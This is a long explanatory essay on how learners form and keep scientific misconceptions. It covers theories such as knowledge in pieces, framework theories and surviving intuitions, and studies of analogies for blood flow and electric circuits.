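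The tutor moves students on by giving them problems that they can solve with the next model but not with their present one. For example, a bulb goes out when someone closes a switch connected directly across it, because the closed switch offers a path with almost no resistance. A student who knows only that a bulb needs a complete loop may expect it to stay lit. The tutor explains only the part of the reasoning that is new. In *Causal Model Progressions as a Foundation for Intelligent Learning Environments* (1990), White and Frederiksen discuss two constraints on a series of models: the models must be consistent about what causes what, and students must be able to learn them.

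Seven high school students tried the tutor. At the start, only one understood that electricity needs a complete circuit, and all seven thought a bulb would stay lit when a closed switch was connected across it. After five hours, all seven could correctly predict whether bulbs would light and could find breaks and short circuits in simple loops. The result is encouraging for such a short course, but the study had no comparison group, so five hours of another kind of teaching might have worked too.

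### What makes a first model safe to build on

A simplified model is upward-compatible if a teacher can extend it to the full account without withdrawing any of it. One example is the rule that a bulb needs a complete path to the battery. It leaves out brightness, but a student who later learns to calculate brightness still needs the rule.

An incompatible model of the same circuit treats the wire as an empty pipe that fills with current from one end. In *Interactive Analogies*, Brophy and Schwartz asked electrical engineering students where to put a fuse to protect the bulb in a torch. Many insisted it had to go between the positive terminal and the bulb, so that the current would blow the fuse before reaching the bulb. The fuse actually works equally well on either side, because the same current flows through the whole loop. A pipe already full of water is a better picture, because a change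 in flow at one point affects the flow everywhere. A teacher can add detail to this picture later without first having to retract it, as they would with the empty pipe.

Perfect compatibility is hard to achieve. White and Frederiksen's zero-order model counts a bulb as on whenever it has any voltage across it. But if the circuit also contains a very large resistor, the bulb may have a small voltage across it and give no visible light. The rule is safe for ordinary exercises, but students have to know where it stops applying. Spiro and colleagues found that stating such limits is a weak safeguard with analogies, because medical students formed misconceptions even when teachers and textbooks had stressed the limits.

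Students may also fill in whatever a compatible model leaves out. In *Explorations in Understanding How Physical Systems Work* (1988), White and Frederiksen report that students who had learned rules for voltage without a physical mechanism made up their own mechanisms. These were wrong and usually conflicted with the rules.

This led to a more careful experiment with 19 undergraduates who had never taken a course in electricity. White, Frederiksen and Spoehr (1993), in *Reductionistic Conceptual Models and the Acquisition of Electrical Expertise*, taught all of them a "transport" model, which divides a wire or resistor into slices and moves charge between neighbouring slices. In each time step, the amount that moves is a fixed fraction of the difference in charge:

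flow = 0.2 × difference in charge

If one slice has a charge of 0 and its neighbour has −5, the difference is 5 and one unit of negative charge moves across, leaving −1 and −4. The difference is now 3, so 0.6 moves, leaving −1.6 and −3.4. This continues until both slices have −2.5. When a battery keeps its two ends at different charges, the flow settles into a steady current, and the same rule produces the usual laws of circuits.

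Ten of the students learned only this model. The other nine also learned, in the first two of six lessons, that charge spreads out because negative particles repel one another. Both groups studied for about four and a half hours on average and did about equally well at predicting whether bulbs would light (84% for the particle group and 83% for the others). But on two circuits that required reasoning about voltage, the particle group averaged 39% and the others 20%. When students had to compare voltages or currents, the particle group scored 81% and the others 66%.

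The group without the particle explanation understood what it had learned, scoring 80% on multiple-choice questions about the transport model. White and colleagues think this group did worse on voltage because it kept the common misconception that the battery sends out current, which seeks the easiest path. The groups were small, and the particle group did slightly worse at designing circuits with two switches (58% against 65%), so the advantage may be limited to voltage.

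This experiment partly supports starting simple, because a better first model apparently prevented a misconception. But that model was also the more detailed one, and a correct account with less detail still allowed the error. The most useful first lesson may therefore be the simplest one that answers the questions students would otherwise answer wrongly.

White and Frederiksen also moved closer to the Illinois group's position. In 1986 they thought that hearing both a current explanation and a voltage explanation would confuse beginners. By 1993 they and Spoehr were arguing that nobody can understand circuits from a single perspective, much like cognitive flexibility theory's call for several representations. They added that the perspectives must fit together. Frederiksen, White and Gutwill reported in 1999 that high school students who saw how three models of electricity derive from one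 another did better on both qualitative and quantitative problems.

### Starting with simple but complete cases

Another way to simplify is to give the learner an easy example of the whole task. Jeroen van Merriënboer, a Dutch education researcher, is closely associated with this approach, called whole-task training. Trainees do the complete job from the beginning, starting with the simplest realistic cases and a lot of help, which trainers withdraw as the trainees improve. De Jong describes a related method in which learners see the material in its full complexity but concentrate on a few interacting elements at a time.

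In the forty-hospital example, an engineer could start with two hospitals and one drug. Each hospital keeps a small reserve and borrows from the other when it runs short. The managers could then see what happens when both run short in the same week. This is much simpler than the real plan, but it includes the borrowing, so the managers have a reason to ask about a shortage across ten hospitals.

Easy cases can mislead too. Two neighbouring hospitals can exchange stock in an hour, and managers who had seen only this case might assume borrowing is always quick. Spiro and colleagues list relying on one example as a form of reductive bias. The trainer would therefore need to vary the cases early, perhaps by making the second pair of hospitals 200 miles apart.

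Cognitive load theory doesn't settle whether teachers should start with isolated parts or with small complete cases. De Jong reports that van Merriënboer and Sweller regard both as consistent with the theory because both begin with few elements and build up. How quickly the material gets harder also matters. Camp, Paas and colleagues (2001) trained people in air traffic control and found that choosing each task according to the trainee's performance or mental effort worked better than a fixed sequence from simple to complex.

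### How this view explains the medical students' errors

White and Frederiksen found that some of their students' mental models differed from the ones they had tried to teach. They denied that this showed "the inevitability of misconceptions" and blamed the form of their models, the order they taught them in or the problems they had chosen. Someone who favours starting simple can make the same argument about the medical students who thought that overstretching causes heart failure.

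On this account, the students began with a bad model, the skeletal muscle curve, which has a descending limb and leaves out activation. A compatible lesson could have started with the idea that a muscle's force depends on both overlap and activation. This is no harder to understand than the curve, and it applies to both kinds of muscle.

The later teaching may also have been inadequate. Blayney and colleagues accept that studying isolated elements may give only a partial understanding, and they rely on a second stage with the complete material to correct it. In that stage, the accounting students worked through problems in which the topics interacted, whereas the medical students may only have read about each topic in a separate part of a textbook.

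The first explanation is more convincing because the students' error contains the incompatible parts of the lesson. The second is harder to defend because their main textbook explained heart failure correctly. The students may have needed more practice with that explanation, as a defender could reply. But if any surviving error counts as proof that the later teaching was inadequate, no result could count against starting simple. The defender would have to define adequate teaching before seeing how the students do.

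### When the parts cannot be separated

Starting with isolated parts works only if each part makes sense by itself. In the accounting problem, the firm must produce 123 units whether or not the student goes on to work out the raw material, and the later steps use this figure without changing it. Hospital reserves that rely on borrowing can't be understood by themselves, and Spiro and colleagues warned that the same is true of the fibres of a heart.

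Their objection applies less to the other ways of simplifying. The voltage across a bulb depends on everything else in its circuit, so a student cannot work it out by studying the bulb alone. White and Frederiksen therefore kept the whole circuit and asked an easier question about it. The lesson with two hospitals keeps the interaction and reduces the number of hospitals. A teacher who accepts the objection can still start simple, as long as the simplification preserves the important relationships.

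Despite their warnings about simplification, Spiro and colleagues accept simple teaching for well-structured subjects. They also say that complexity can confuse learners who meet it too early, and that leaving it out is useful for people who will not study a subject further. They want teachers to introduce complexity as soon as learners are ready, and hope that better teaching methods will make learners ready sooner.

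This concession covers most of the evidence for starting simple. Blayney and colleagues describe accounting as a "rule-based" subject, and circuits follow a small number of exact laws, so Spiro's group could accept all these results without changing their view of medicine. But the concession may also cover heart muscle. A muscle fibre produces force in a complicated way, but the process follows regular principles, and by the group's own distinction a subject can be complex without being irregular. If heart muscle is well structured, a simple and compatible first lesson might have prevented the group's best-known example of a misconception.

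### Where the predictions differ

Both views predict that simplified lessons can hold back people who already know a subject fairly well, so the expertise reversal effect doesn't favour either of them. The views differ on why. According to cognitive load theory, redundant material uses up attention, which should lower scores without producing any particular mistake. If early models harden, learners should instead make the specific mistakes their first model encourages. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to record which wrong answers people give as well as how many.

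The views also differ on first models that are compatible with the full account. Suppose one group of students begins with a compatible simplification, a second with an incompatible one and a third with the full account, and all three then take the same advanced course. Defenders of starting simple would expect the first group to do best on unfamiliar cases a year later, with persistent errors mainly in the second group. Spiro and colleagues would also expect trouble in the second group, but in an ill-structured subject they would expect some in the first as well, because even a correct simple model can give students a false sense of understanding.

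## The views that misconceptions are loose fragments or surviving intuitions

Spiro's group and the defenders of starting simple disagree about how to teach, but both assume that learners have a model of the subject. Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that learners often don't have one. On that view, a student who blames heart failure on stretching may have put the explanation together during the interview, and might have given a different one if the interviewer had begun with a different patient. Other researchers accept that people have wrong models but doubt that learning the right one removes them. If they are right, a medical student who becomes a cardiologist still has the old idea and has to suppress it.

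### Knowledge in pieces

diSessa's account is called knowledge in pieces. According to diSessa (2018), in *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"*, intuitive understanding consists of many small ideas about how things happen, which diSessa calls p-prims (short for "phenomenological primitives"). One is that more effort brings more result. Another is that when two influences compete, the stronger one gets its way. These ideas usually work in ordinary life. Someone who pushes a trolley harder does make it go faster. But they fail elsewhere. People tend to assume that if one quantity falls, a related quantity falls too, yet denting a shape can reduce its area while making its outline longer.

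diSessa argues that it is a mistake to call a p-prim true or false, or to say that anyone believes it. A p-prim comes to mind only when something in the situation prompts it. People have no word for it and may not know they are using it, so a teacher can't simply ask them to give it up.

This makes some stable errors harder to interpret. The valve theory of the thermostat could be a settled belief, or the idea of "more effort, more result" could produce it afresh each time a cold householder reaches for the dial. If the same situation keeps prompting the same small idea, the person will behave just like someone with a fixed theory, so a researcher has to change the situation to tell the two apart.

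diSessa's clearest example is a student called J, whom an interviewer asked to explain what happens when you toss a ball into the air. J gave the physicist's answer: once the ball leaves the hand, only gravity acts on it, slowing it down and then bringing it back. The interviewer then asked what happens at the top of the toss. J started again and, over a few minutes, built a different explanation, in which the hand gives the ball an upward force that gradually fades. At the top this force balances gravity, and then gravity wins. This is a common error, because the hand exerts no force on the ball after letting go.

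The interviewer had suspected that the top of the toss, which looks like a moment of balance, would make J think of competing forces. Over the next four sessions, the interviewer pointed out contradictions in J's account (the upward force could not be zero at the top and also balance gravity there) and taught J the correct explanation on a computer. J then explained the toss perfectly. But when the interviewer asked J to leave out a side point about energy, J went back to the two-force explanation. J said afterwards that the two explanations were really the same.

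Another student, K, began with the two-force explanation. When the interviewer drew attention to other parts of the toss, K switched to the correct account, explained why, and never went back. A grader who saw only their first answers would have concluded that J understood the toss and K had a misconception.

J's switching is hard to explain if a misconception is a single belief that a student either has or lacks. But the switching itself was stable for months, and K behaved much like someone replacing one theory with another. diSessa calls J's case particularly dramatic, so it shows that such switching can happen, but not how often it does.

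A study by Dufresne and colleagues, which diSessa also describes, shows the same effect in groups. They showed university students simulations of a ball rolling along a track that dips and then returns to its original height, and asked which motion looked most realistic. Engineering students preferred the correct motion when they saw the ball alone. When a second ball rolled at constant speed along a flat track beside it, they switched to a motion that none of them had chosen before. Social science students hardly changed their answers and did better than the engineers in the two-ball version. Interviews suggested that the second ball led the engineers to compare the two motions and expect them to "come out even". The engineers had learned that balancing matters in physics but had not yet learned which quantities balance.

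### The same principle in a new setting

Context can also stop people from using something they have already learned. Joseph Wagner interviewed a first-year statistics student, M, about the law of large numbers, which says that averages from large samples tend to fall closer to the long-run average than averages from small ones. M had learned to apply this to coin tosses. Wagner then showed M a spinner with seven blue segments and three green ones, and asked whether blue was more likely to come up between 40% and 60% of the time with many spins or with few.

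The correct answer is few spins. With ten spins, there is about a 34% chance of getting four, five or six blues. With a thousand, the share of blue will almost certainly be close to 70%, so the chance of a result between 40% and 60% is practically zero. M said the number of spins made no difference because it was "not like the coins". M understood the chances on a single spin but didn't see that the spinner had a long-run average, and was surprised when simulated results clustered around 70%.

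Later, M could not say whether a large or small post office was more likely to record an unusually high average height among the men who registered there in a day. Wagner then asked about sampling men at a university to find their average height. M immediately said a larger sample would be "more representative", and then used this idea to solve the post office problem. M already had a useful intuition, but the post office question had not prompted it.

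Skilled people may have many separate methods too. John Smith studied students who had mastered fractions and found that they used many strategies, each suited to particular problems. They used the general methods from their lessons, such as finding a common denominator, mostly when nothing else worked. So a learner whose knowledge is in pieces isn't necessarily a poor learner. On diSessa's account, experts have a reliable way of reaching the same answer from whichever features of a problem they notice.

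*A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) puts the number of p-prims in the hundreds or thousands. This weakens the account, because with so many available, a researcher can nearly always find one to explain an answer after hearing it. J's interview is better evidence because the interviewer suspected in advance which question would change the explanation. M's interviews are weaker on this point because, as diSessa concedes, they do not show which intuitions were at work.

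### The case against replacing misconceptions

In *Misconceptions Reconceived*, Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994) argued that trying to remove the ideas behind learners' errors may be a mistake if those ideas are useful elsewhere. They were opposing a view they found throughout the previous 15 years or so of research, that misconceptions interfere with learning, so teachers should confront them and replace them with the correct concepts.

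Their main objection starts from a point most researchers in the field accept, that people learn by building on what they already know. If a student's existing ideas about force are simply wrong and have to be discarded, the student has nothing from which to build the right idea. Smith and colleagues conclude that even stubborn misconceptions must have roots in knowledge that works in some situations, and that researchers missed this because they tested students only where their ideas fail.

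For example, many children compare decimals as if they were whole numbers. A child who ignores the decimal point will correctly say that 3.671 is greater than 3.4, but will also say that 3.15 is greater than 3.4. The child's knowledge of whole numbers is sound, but the child has to learn where it applies. This error comes from earlier lessons. Smith and colleagues say that misconceptions in elementary mathematics usually do, whereas researchers trace those about force and motion to everyday experience of pushing and pulling things.

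Smith and colleagues also doubt that an idea is a separate unit that a teacher can remove and replace. The physics education researcher John Clement had found students moving between correct and incorrect approaches while working on a single problem. When a teacher sets a misconception against the correct concept, the student needs a standard for deciding which is better. Confrontation doesn't supply one, and students may conclude from it that their efforts to understand are worthless. Smith and colleagues still want lively arguments in class, including ones that expose contradictions.

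A classroom exercise on bicycles shows the kind of student reasoning they would rather build on. diSessa asked education students with no background in physics what stops a bicycle's frame from falling. They usually said at first that the spokes below the hub hold it up, the way a pile of books holds up the one on top. Many withdrew this as soon as someone pointed out that the spokes are under tension, since a spoke that pulls down on the hub can't also be propping it up. Some needed convincing that the spokes are under tension, and were persuaded by the fact that a plucked spoke vibrates like a stretched rubber band. Although their first answer was usually wrong, the students reasoned sensibly about forces they could not see.

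By the same argument, a teacher of the medical students who applied the skeletal muscle curve to the heart could keep the curve and explain why heart muscle behaves differently. But some errors, such as the belief in a downturn on the graph for the whole heart, leave less to keep. Smith and colleagues allow that some flawed ideas may play no part in expert reasoning, so a teacher still has to decide which ideas to refine and which to drop.

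### Framework theories and the shape of the Earth

Other researchers think learners' errors are more coherent than this. The psychologist Stella Vosniadou argues that children start with a framework theory, a set of basic assumptions about the physical world that limits which specific models they can form. The models change fairly easily, but the framework changes slowly.

Vosniadou's best-known evidence concerns the shape of the Earth. Young children assume that the ground is flat and that anything without support falls down, and they have to reconcile this with adults telling them that the Earth is round. In interviews with Vosniadou and William Brewer, published in 1992, some children described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. Others described a ball flattened where people live, or two Earths, a flat one that people stand on and a round one in the sky. Each of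 these models lets the child accept what the adult said and still believe that the ground is flat.

If Vosniadou is right, a correct statement can produce a new misconception when a learner interprets it through an old assumption. Spiro's group thinks something similar happened when medical students read about heart failure, except that the students' existing model came partly from earlier lessons. Vosniadou's view also gives teachers a reason to ask how a learner has understood a statement, because a child who pictures the Earth as hollow will still agree that it is round.

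A supporter of knowledge in pieces could reply that the interview itself produced these models. A child who has never wondered where people live on a round Earth has to say something when a researcher asks, and the hollow Earth is an intelligent answer to make up on the spot. J also came up with the two-force explanation in minutes, even though it sounded like a complete theory.

Researchers have tested this disagreement most directly with the concept of force. Ioannides and Vosniadou reported in 2002 that children used the word "force" with a few consistent meanings. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, built on that work to compare the two views and reached a conflicting result. They concluded that neither "coherence" nor "fragmentation" was clearly defined, so part of the disagreement may be about how much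 consistency counts as a theory.

Later studies suggest that the answer depends on which students researchers test. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark et al., 2014) describes a series of international studies in which the consistency of students' explanations of force varied substantially. Earlier studies in the series had found differences between every city and country they compared. Clark and colleagues found none between two Turkish cities, although students differed by school grade and academic major. Schooling or language might therefore affect how consistent students' explanations are. If so, neither side can generalize from one group of children to all learners.

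### Filing a process as a substance

The psychologist Micheline Chi attributes the difficulty to the category a learner puts a concept in. People sort things into broad kinds, such as substances and processes, and assume that each thing has the properties of its kind. A substance, for example, can run out, sit in a container or move from one place to another. *Knowledge and Understanding of the Natural World*, from the National Academies Press, gives the example of a child who thinks fire is a substance, when it is a sign that something is burning, and so draws the wrong conclusions about its other properties.

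Errors within a category should be much easier to correct. A child who thinks germs are tiny insects already classifies them as living things and only needs to learn what kind. Heat, light and electric current are harder on this account because learners treat them as substances rather than as processes that emerge from many small interactions, a category they may not have yet.

The theory explains some of the errors in the heart research, such as treating cardiac output as an amount of blood. It explains the overstretching account of heart failure less well, because students who gave that account knew that contraction was a process but were wrong about what made it fail.

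In *Why "Conceptual Ecology" Is a Good Idea* (2002), diSessa complained that nobody had explained how these categories work in the mind or how people acquire them. Chi's theory is still testable. It predicts that learners who classify electric current as a substance will make substance-like errors about it in every problem, including expecting a battery to store it and a bulb to use it up. A learner who made one of these errors but not the others would be better evidence for separate intuitions than for Chi's theory.

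### Old ideas that survive beside new ones

A wrong idea might survive after the person learns the right one, whatever the wrong idea is made of. The physicist Eric Mazur gave his students the Force Concept Inventory, a test that asks about forces in everyday language. Amin, Levin and Levrini (2022) recount in *Theorizing Concept Learning in Physics Education Research* that one student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "how I usually think about these things", so the student evidently had both ways of thinking.

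In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel of Occidental College used an early version of their timed quiz to look for surviving intuitions. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements on ten subjects as true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth". If learning science overwrites intuition, the conflicting statements should take no longer to judge than the others.

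Students were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, although in inheritance and mechanics the difference in speed could have been chance. Here are the results for five of the subjects:

| | Correct, no conflict | Correct, conflict | Time, no conflict | Time, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.5 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 3.2 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
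| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.8 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Shtulman and Valcarcel's larger 2012 version tested 150 undergraduates on the same ten subjects. Bonar, in *Science Fact or Fiction*, reports that students were again slower and less accurate on conflicting statements in every subject, whether people usually learn the correct idea in early childhood or late adolescence. Students' overall accuracy ranged from 59% to 89%. Students with more expertise in a subject took longer over its conflicting statements than those with less. This fits the idea that scientific knowledge competes with intuition, since a student who never learned the science has only the intuition.

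The low scores weaken part of this evidence. In the 2011 data, students got about half of the conflicting statements on mechanics and evolution right, which is what guessing would produce. Many of them may never have learned the science, so their errors can't show that an old idea survived it. Shtulman and Valcarcel found that most of the delays remained when they counted only correct answers, although some of those answers would have been lucky guesses. A few of the statements were also debatable. Shtulman and Valcarcel marked "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame contains hot gas and soot, so a well-informed student might reasonably disagree.

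The delay has another possible explanation. Most people have lifted a brick, so they can say at once that bricks have weight. To decide whether bubbles have weight, they may have to reason that a bubble contains air, that air is matter and that matter has weight. This takes longer even for someone who never thought bubbles were weightless. Researchers could test this explanation by adding statements that are just as unfamiliar but have no intuitive answer, and seeing whether people are equally slow.

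### Better answers, but no faster

If the old idea is still competing, better teaching should help people choose the right answer, but they should still choose more slowly than when nothing competes. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tested this in two experiments on life and matter, with statements such as "air occupies space" and "bacteria need nutrients".

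In the first, 100 undergraduates judged 480 statements. Some saw scientific images between statements, such as force diagrams before questions about weight. Others saw everyday images, such as dumbbells and scales, or no images. Those who saw scientific images were somewhat more accurate but no faster. Across all groups, people took 124 milliseconds longer to judge counterintuitive statements correctly than intuitive ones.

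In the second experiment, 138 undergraduates took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which taught the scientific principles and corrected common misconceptions. The accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4 on the topic they had studied, with no such fall on the other topic. The delay also shrank by 37 milliseconds, but it did so on both topics, which suggests that the cause was practice with the task rather than the tutorial. Young and Shtulman (2020) found the same pattern in elementary school children in an earlier study, *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*. After a shorter tutorial, the children judged 75% of counterintuitive statements correctly, up from 65%, but were no quicker.

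These results are stronger than the earlier ones because the adults mostly knew the science, getting 81% of the counterintuitive statements right even before the tutorial. The surviving intuition delayed their answers by about an eighth of a second, which hardly matters to someone with an afternoon to think. The errors matter more, but a short lesson removed more than half of the gap in accuracy. However, the students took the second test straight after the lesson and might have lost the gain within a month.

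Scientists show a similar delay. Biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living than at classifying animals as living, and science professors across ten subjects were slower on counterintuitive statements than on matched intuitive ones. Shtulman and Young caution that a biologist who works on reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else, and that the science professors were experts in only some of the ten subjects. A better test would ask experts about their own specialty, such as cardiologists about hearts.

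### What brain scans add

Steve Masson, Patrice Potvin and colleagues (2014) used brain imaging to look for the suppression itself. They scanned science novices and experts who were judging whether pictures of simple electric circuits were correct. Some pictures showed a bulb alight with only one wire between it and the battery. This is impossible, but many beginners think one wire is enough. On these pictures, the experts showed more activity than the novices in brain areas that researchers associate with inhibition, the holding back of a response. Masson and colleagues suggested that the experts still had the one-wire idea and were suppressing it.

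Other imaging studies have found similar activity when people correctly judge that a large object and a small one fall at the same rate. Shtulman and Young name two of the areas that tend to be involved, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and link them to both inhibition and error monitoring.

That double role limits what the circuit study can show. An expert who sees a picture of a bulb lit through one wire notices a mistake, while a novice who thinks one wire is enough does not. The experts' brain activity could therefore have come from noticing the mistake, with no old idea left to suppress. Researchers can infer a particular thought from activity in a region only if they assume that the region does just one job. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* appropriately hedges this inference, saying that the areas are active "presumably because" people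 have to inhibit an intuitive response.

Researchers could separate the explanations by showing experts two kinds of impossible circuit, one that matches a common misconception and one that nobody has ever found plausible. Both contain a mistake, but only the first should require experts to suppress an intuition. If the first produced more activity in the same experts, the case for a surviving intuition would be much stronger.

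Some people with Alzheimer's disease return to childlike explanations, for example that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink, even when they have plenty of time to answer. Like the scans, this suggests that the early idea was there all along. But the disease damages memory and reasoning as well as inhibition, so these people may have lost the scientific explanation and worked out a simple one in its place.

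Almost all of this research concerns ideas that people formed in childhood and used for years. It can't show whether a wrong model from a single lesson, such as an overseer's morning of training, would survive in the same way. Such a model could be easier to displace. But if it matches an older intuition, as overstretching does, correcting the lesson might leave the intuition in place.

### What would tell the accounts apart

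The rival camps disagree less than they once did. Amin and colleagues find wide agreement that a learner's knowledge is a system of many elements, that it is less coherent than a physicist's, and that learning involves reorganizing it. They also cite Bruce Sherin's summary of what the camps agree on, which includes that change is slow, that answers vary with context, and that learners form hybrids of old and new ideas. diSessa notes that no one thinks children are completely unsystematic. The remaining question about beginners is how systematic they are.

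The coexistence view is about what happens to the old idea after learning, so it is compatible with either view of what beginners believe. A person could suppress a whole theory or a single intuition. J might even be an example, having learned the correct account and kept the other one. A timed quiz can't show whether the surviving idea is a theory, because each statement tests only one judgement.

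*What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* argues that the theory view and the fragment view predict different behaviour, and reports pilot studies that give some support to the fragment view. The same approach could work for misconceptions about heart failure. Endurance athletes often have enlarged hearts that pump very well, so a researcher could ask medical students about both an athlete's heart and a failing one, then repeat the questions with a strict time limit.

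| If the student has... | Failing, enlarged heart | Athlete's enlarged heart | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a coherent wrong theory | blames stretching | expects it to be weak too | gives the same answers |
| loose intuitions | blames stretching | expects it to be strong, because training builds muscle | may change with the wording |
| the correct account and a surviving intuition | explains it correctly | expects it to be strong | is slower, and sometimes blames stretching |

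The heart-failure interviews don't show which of these rows fits the students. The overstretching count recorded whether a student gave the explanation, not whether the same student would have applied it to a healthy heart of the same size. Some students also mentioned other mechanisms, which is slightly more consistent with loose intuitions but doesn't rule out a single theory. Students might also fall into different rows, as J and K did, so the researcher would have to report each student's pattern of answers, not just the average.

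## Do analogies cause the errors? Plumbing for blood flow and water for electric current

Spiro and colleagues think misconceptions often come from the analogies teachers use to introduce a subject. They argue that students who meet a difficult concept through a single striking comparison tend to go on understanding only the parts of the concept that the comparison covers.

An error that resembles an analogy did not necessarily come from it. If the analogy is a cause, people who learned the subject through a different analogy, or without one, should make the error less often. Few studies have made this comparison, and the most useful ones concern electric current, not blood flow.

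### Blood vessels as household pipes

Teachers often explain blood flow by comparing the vessels to household plumbing. In a rigid pipe under steady pressure, resistance is the main thing that opposes the flow, and it depends mostly on the pipe's width. If the flow is smooth, halving the radius makes the resistance 16 times greater. Blood vessels resist flow in much the same way, so the comparison is a good way to teach resistance.

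But the heart pumps in beats, and blood vessels stretch, so physiologists use a broader term, impedance, for everything that opposes the flow. It includes resistance and the effects of elasticity and inertia. The stretchy vessel walls take in blood on each beat and push it onwards afterwards, and the heart has to speed up a mass of blood every time it beats.

Medical students often ignored these two effects or turned them into resistance, according to Spiro and colleagues. For example, students thought stretchiness mattered because a stretchy vessel can change its width, which changes its resistance. They had usually already been taught a full account of impedance, and they knew that blood vessels stretch. But they had taken from the plumbing analogy the idea that resistance is the only opposition to flow worth considering, which is a consequence of the pipes being rigid.

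This makes the error hard to notice, because a student asked whether arteries stretch will answer correctly. But an older patient's aorta may be stiff without being narrow, so the pressure rises more sharply with each beat. A student who looks only for narrowing can't explain that sharper rise.

The errors closely match the gaps in the plumbing analogy, which is a good reason to suspect that the analogy causes them. Another possible cause is a formula also taught in physiology courses, in which flow equals the pressure difference divided by the resistance. The formula leaves out stretch and inertia, so a student who relied on it could make the same mistakes without using the analogy.

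Some errors about blood flow don't come from the plumbing analogy. Versteeg (2021), in *At the heart of learning*, reports a study with Paul Steendijk in which 156 first-year medical students in Leiden answered questions about pressure, flow and resistance and explained their answers in writing. Some wrote that blood is compressed when a vessel narrows, which doesn't happen to blood or to water in a pipe.

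Other students assumed that when one of several parallel vessels closes, all its blood goes through the others, so the total flow stays the same. But the closure raises the total resistance, so the total flow falls unless the pressure rises. Another error was to think that adding a resistance always increases the total. Adding a vessel in parallel lowers it, because the blood has another path. The students had been assigned a textbook section on how to combine resistances, and a lecture had covered it too. Versteeg classified the errors by type and did not test where each one came from, but people make the same two mistakes about electric circuits.

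### Eight ways an analogy can mislead

Spiro and colleagues describe eight ways in which an analogy can produce a misconception. They also divide the shortcomings of analogies into information that is missing, misleading or wrongly focused. The eight fit into these groups roughly as follows:

| Shortcoming | How it misleads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The source has nothing to match an important feature of the target | Taps run at steady pressure, so students forget that the heart speeds up the blood on each beat |
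| Misleading | A property of the source has consequences that don't apply to the target | Pipes are rigid, so students treat all opposition to flow as resistance |
| Misleading | Students add a feature that the target doesn't have | The force of a stretched skeletal muscle fibre eventually falls, so students expect the same of an overfilled heart |
| Misleading | Students carry over an inconspicuous property directly | The group describe skeletal fibres as always fully activated, so students ignore changes in the heart's activation |
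| Misleading | A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance" means stretchiness, but students picture vessels giving way to the blood or obeying the nervous system |
| Misleading | A loosely chosen word suggests the wrong picture | Teachers say that blood "pools" in the veins, so students imagine it leaving the circulation |
| Wrongly focused | The comparison describes how something looks but not what causes it | A failing heart resembles a saggy balloon, so students blame stretching |
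| Wrongly focused | The comparison works at the wrong scale | Soap bubbles help to explain the lungs, but the important detail is inside the wall of the bubble |

When a small soap bubble is connected to a large one, the small one empties into the large one. The tiny air sacs in the lungs don't do this, because they secrete a substance that lowers surface tension. A student has to think about the fluid in the bubble's wall to see why the substance matters, but the usual picture shows only two connected bubbles.

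One analogy can also mislead in several ways at once. Comparing a muscle fibre to a rowing crew gives a good idea of the little arms that do the pulling. But it wrongly suggests that the arms all pull at the same time, and it leaves out what happens to the fibre's width.

The list gives teachers useful things to check, but it is weak evidence about causes. The examples came up in studies with other purposes. Spiro and colleagues give no counts for them and had no comparison group.

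They also say the analogies had different origins. Some came from teachers who warned about their limits, and some from teachers or textbook authors who had the misconception themselves. Students made up others, such as the comparison between a single muscle fibre and the whole heart. In those cases the error may have come first, and removing the analogy would not correct it.

### Water and crowds as pictures of electric current

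Electric current is a better subject for testing whether analogies cause errors, because people use two common analogies for it and each should make different problems easy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner used this difference in a well-known pair of experiments, reported in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), to test whether people reason with an analogy or only borrow its vocabulary. Someone can say that current "flows" without thinking about water.

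The experiments used very simple circuits. Voltage, in volts, is the push that a battery supplies. Current, in amperes, is how much charge passes a point each second. Resistance, in ohms, is how strongly a component holds the current back. They are related by Ohm's law:

current = voltage ÷ resistance

A 6-volt battery connected to a 3-ohm resistor therefore gives a current of 2 amperes. Someone can add a second, identical component in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

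| What is added | Calculation | Total current |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 ÷ 3 | 2 amperes |
| A resistor in series | 6 ÷ (3 + 3) | 1 ampere |
| A resistor in parallel | (6 ÷ 3) + (6 ÷ 3) | 4 amperes |
| A battery in series | (6 + 6) ÷ 3 | 4 amperes |
| A battery in parallel | 6 ÷ 3 | 2 amperes |

Many beginners think that more force gives more flow and more obstacles give less. This rule works when a second battery or resistor is added in series. But it wrongly predicts that adding a second resistor in parallel reduces the total current. The current doubles, because each resistor gets the full 6 volts and carries its own 2 amperes. The rule also predicts that a second battery in parallel will raise the current, but it stays the same.

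In the water analogy, a battery is a raised tank, a wire is a pipe and a resistor is a narrow section of pipe. The pressure at the bottom of the tank depends on the height of the water. A second tank on top of the first doubles the height, so it doubles the pressure and the flow. A second tank beside the first leaves the height unchanged, so the water flows at the same rate but lasts longer. Someone who understands this should get the problems about batteries in series and in parallel right. The resistor problems are harder, because two narrow sections look like two obstacles whether they are in series or in parallel.

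In the crowd analogy, current is a stream of people and a resistor is a barrier with a gate in it. Two gates in a row slow the crowd down, while two gates side by side let twice as many people through. The analogy makes the resistor problems easy, but a crowd has no obvious equivalent of two batteries.

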